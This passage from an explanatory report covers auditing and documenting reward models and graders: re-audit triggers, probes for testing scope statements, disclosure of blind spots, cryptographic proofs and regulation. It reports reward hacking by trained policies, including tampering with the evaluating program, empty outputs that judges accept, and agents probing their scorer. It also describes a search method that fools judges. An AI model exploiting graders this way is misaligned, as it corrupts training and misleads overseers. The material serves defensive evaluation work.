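| A new policy, or training beyond the audited number of steps | Label a fresh sample of the policy's outputs. |
| A sudden change in the pass rate, or in the length or format of outputs | Label a fresh sample, starting with accepted outputs. |
| A new judge model, prompt or software version | Rescore a stored set of labelled outputs. |
| An edit to an instruction, environment, reference solution or test | Run the do-nothing and reference-solution checks on every affected task. |
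| New tools, network access or much longer runs | Redo the inventory of loci, then label a fresh sample. |
| A confirmed exploit, or a failure in real use | Search past accepted outputs for the same fault, repair the instrument and repeat the audit. |
| New requirements or labelling guidelines | Rewrite the target and criterion, then relabel the affected outputs. |
| Six months without any of these | Label a small fresh sample. |

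If the scores on a stored set of outputs change, the instrument has changed, because the outputs are the same. Finding new kinds of mistakes that the policy has learned requires fresh samples, because the stored set contains only old outputs.

A fairly small fresh sample can show whether the instrument has become much worse. Suppose the documented false positive rate is 15%, and the developer decides to repeat the full audit if the instrument accepts 13 or more of 50 wrong outputs. If the rate hasn't changed, the developer will repeat the audit unnecessarily about 3% of the time. If the rate has doubled to 30%, the developer will detect the increase about 78% of the time. When three-quarters of the policy's outputs are right, the developer needs to label about 200 to find 50 wrong ones.

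One good check result during training is not enough. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that could alter the program that evaluated them. Early attempts to do so failed, the policies stopped trying for a while, and later attempts succeeded, so a check during the pause would have been falsely reassuring. This pattern occurred most readily when legitimate rewards were scarce.

Each audit should add a dated row to the statement instead of replacing the old one. A false positive rate of 31% in April is more worrying if the rate was 15% in March. Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, argue that a model card is a snapshot of a system that keeps changing. They also criticise Reward Reports, which have a changelog but don't track performance on key metrics over time.

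### Testing someone else's statement

Someone who has received an instrument and its scope statement can learn a lot in an afternoon, starting with these probes:

- Submit nothing. This is worth trying first because empty outputs are a common weakness. In one training experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, they made up 88% of a judge's false positives.
- Submit the reference solution, then a correct solution that looks quite different. If only the first passes, the criterion is probably narrower than the statement suggests.
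- Change something that the statement lists as having no effect, such as the reasoning, and score the output again. Then change something that should have an effect.
- Score the same output five times. If the verdict varies, the statement should mention it.
- Take 20 accepted outputs from the intended policy and check them by hand.

The last probe needs an expected number for comparison. In the March audit of the invented repair tests, 24 of the 240 accepted patches (10%) were wrong, so a sample of 20 should contain about two wrong ones. Six or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so a reader who found six should doubt that the documented rates apply to this policy.

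Failing a probe is strong evidence of a problem, but passing one proves little. For example, a test suite that correctly rejects an empty patch may still accept many incorrect patches.

Readers can also test how specific a statement is by covering the instrument's name and asking whether the text would fit a competing instrument equally well. Mehta and colleagues describe a partly published filing about the "hot search" algorithm of the Chinese social network Weibo. Two researchers who read the filing found it so general that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed its contents.

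Some gaps matter less because the user can fill them. If the error rates are missing, or apply to another policy, the user can label a sample. If there is no target property, the user can write one for their own purpose and compare it with the criterion. Other omissions should stop use until the provider supplies the information:

- There is no fixed version, so tomorrow's instrument may differ from the one the user tested.
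- The criterion is missing and the user can't inspect the code. For a reward model, the equivalent is no information about who labelled the data or what instructions they followed.
- The statement doesn't cover whether the policy can alter the tests, the grader or the stored result.
- For training, nobody has checked a sample of accepted outputs, and the user can't do so either.

Someone using a reward model or verifier may be able to accept more risk when selecting answers than when training a model, because a bad choice among four answers affects one person, while a bad reward can affect everything the trained model writes.

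### What outsiders can find out

How much an outsider can check depends on what the provider releases. The Odoo tasks come with separate files for the instruction, environment, solution and verifier, along with the settings that generated them, so anyone can repeat the basic checks. The Qwen report discloses an unusual amount about its methods, including the accuracy of its task-quality judge, the frequency of suspicious behaviour and the judges' prompts. But its training experiments use internal models, and outsiders can't rerun the two that use different versions of "Qwen-Turbo".

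Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research. Code was available for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%. An outsider with only the code can test a verifier on new outputs, but can't check which outputs it accepted in the published experiment.

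Outsiders have the most trouble checking what a developer claims to exclude. Reading OpenAI's policy or using the finished model could not have shown them that the company had accidentally graded the chain of thought. Redwood Research could review the evidence because OpenAI published an analysis and its staff discussed it with the reviewers. A reader of a scope statement should therefore ask how the provider enforces each exclusion and when it last checked that the exclusion held.

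Published documentation often lacks the most useful entries. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) studied the information that can be extracted automatically about models on Hugging Face. The fields that identify a model were almost always complete, but information on limitations, safety, responsible use and datasets was sparse or absent.

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined documentation for five leading models and 100 Hugging Face model cards. They found 947 different section names, with information about usage under 97 of them. They then had language models score the documentation of 50 models for completeness. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. These scores measure only whether a provider covers a topic, so they can't show whether the information is true. Scoring all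 50 models cost less than $3, so this is a cheap way to find gaps, but it doesn't replace running the probes.

Information missing from a model card may exist elsewhere. *ES-Trace* (2026) looked for information on ethical sourcing in the documentation of 26 code-writing models. Model cards alone contained no evidence for 55% of the combinations of model and topic. Following their references to papers, code repositories and other pages reduced this to 34%. The field for carbon emissions was absent from every card, although some of the technical papers discussed emissions. An hour checking the references is worthwhile before concluding that a provider never measured something, and providers could make this search unnecessary by putting the information in one place.

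### Should a grader's blind spots be public?

Models or people could use a list of known failures to cheat. Agents with internet access might find the list, and later models might learn it from their training data. People have a motive to use it if their pay or their company's place on a leaderboard depends on the score. The concern is reasonable because the agents in the Hugging Face incident seem to have been trying to understand how their scorer worked.

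Secrecy gives little protection during training, however, because a policy can find weaknesses by trial and error. In the experiment mentioned earlier in which five of ten runs collapsed, the policy mostly settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps, without needing any documentation. Outsiders who can query a judge thousands of times may also find its weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi report a method that searched for misleading phrases among a judge's own likely outputs and raised the false positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. That is an upper limit, since more realistic versions of the method reached at most 58%.

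Secrecy is more useful for a final evaluation that each model takes only once, because there is no opportunity for trial and error. A provider can also publish the kind of fault and its frequency, and hold back working examples until it has repaired the fault. For instance, a developer deciding whether to train on the repair tests needs to know that they accepted 31% of wrong patches and that most of those patches worked only for the tested inputs, but doesn't need the names of the affected tasks.

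*Position* (2026), a paper on fairness evaluations of generative models, recommends a similar compromise when full disclosure isn't feasible. The evaluator should still publish the details of the test, such as the range of prompts, the generation settings and how it counted refusals. It can replace confidential material with summaries, such as a description of the mix of people who rated the outputs. The provider can also give an outside auditor the complete list of failures and publish the auditor's conclusions. This works only if readers trust the auditor and the auditor can choose which outputs to examine.

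Even after a good audit, a user of a hosted reward model can't tell whether the provider is still running the audited model or has switched to a cheaper one. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with cryptography. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which fixes them without revealing them. Each score then comes with a proof that the committed model produced it for that request, with the declared settings and verification program. An auditor can check the proof without rerunning the model or receiving its full weights.

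The prototype worked with reward models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Producing a proof took between 50 and 206 seconds, and checking one took between 2 and 5 seconds. Proving a million scores from a training run would take at least a year and a half on one such system, so the method is better suited to spot checks. If a provider used a cheaper model for 5% of requests, an auditor who asked for proofs for 60 randomly chosen requests would miss this about 5% of the time, provided the provider couldn't predict the selection.

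The proofs don't cover the first step, in which software converts the text into the model's numerical input. They also require simplified arithmetic, and the simplified model agreed with the original on only 93.5% to 99% of pairs. The error rates in the scope statement should therefore be measured on the simplified model. The proofs can establish that the provider ran the declared reward model, but Liao and colleagues state that their method doesn't prove the model is well trained, unbiased or aligned.

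### What regulators and laboratories require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a model documentation form, which draws on a list in Annex XI of the EU's AI Act. The annex requires developers to document, among other things, what a model is designed to optimise for. This is close to a target property, but a developer could meet the requirement in one sentence, and the annex doesn't mention error rates for the reward models and verifiers used in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under EU and Californian law, addresses the catastrophic and systemic risks of whole models. According to Blockport, the company must revise its reports if further training changes a model's capabilities. Such a change should also trigger a new audit of any grader used on that model.

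OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, comes closer to proposing a scope statement. It recommends requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of a system. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases, and OpenAI describes matching their standard as an aspiration.

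The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main recommendations. Developers should check the quality of training tasks, both by hand and with AI agents, and tune graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment. Automated graders shouldn't receive the model's reasoning. Developers should store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, which would help an auditor later find out what a grader accepted. These measures cover parts of the criterion, the loci and the known failures. The newspaper's list doesn't include a grader's error rates, time horizon or permitted uses. The proposal applies only to reinforcement learning, so it wouldn't cover a reward model that a company uses to choose answers for its customers.

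By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to public release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Each review would also be a good time to check the graders' scope statements, because the model has just finished a stage of training and its mistakes may have changed.
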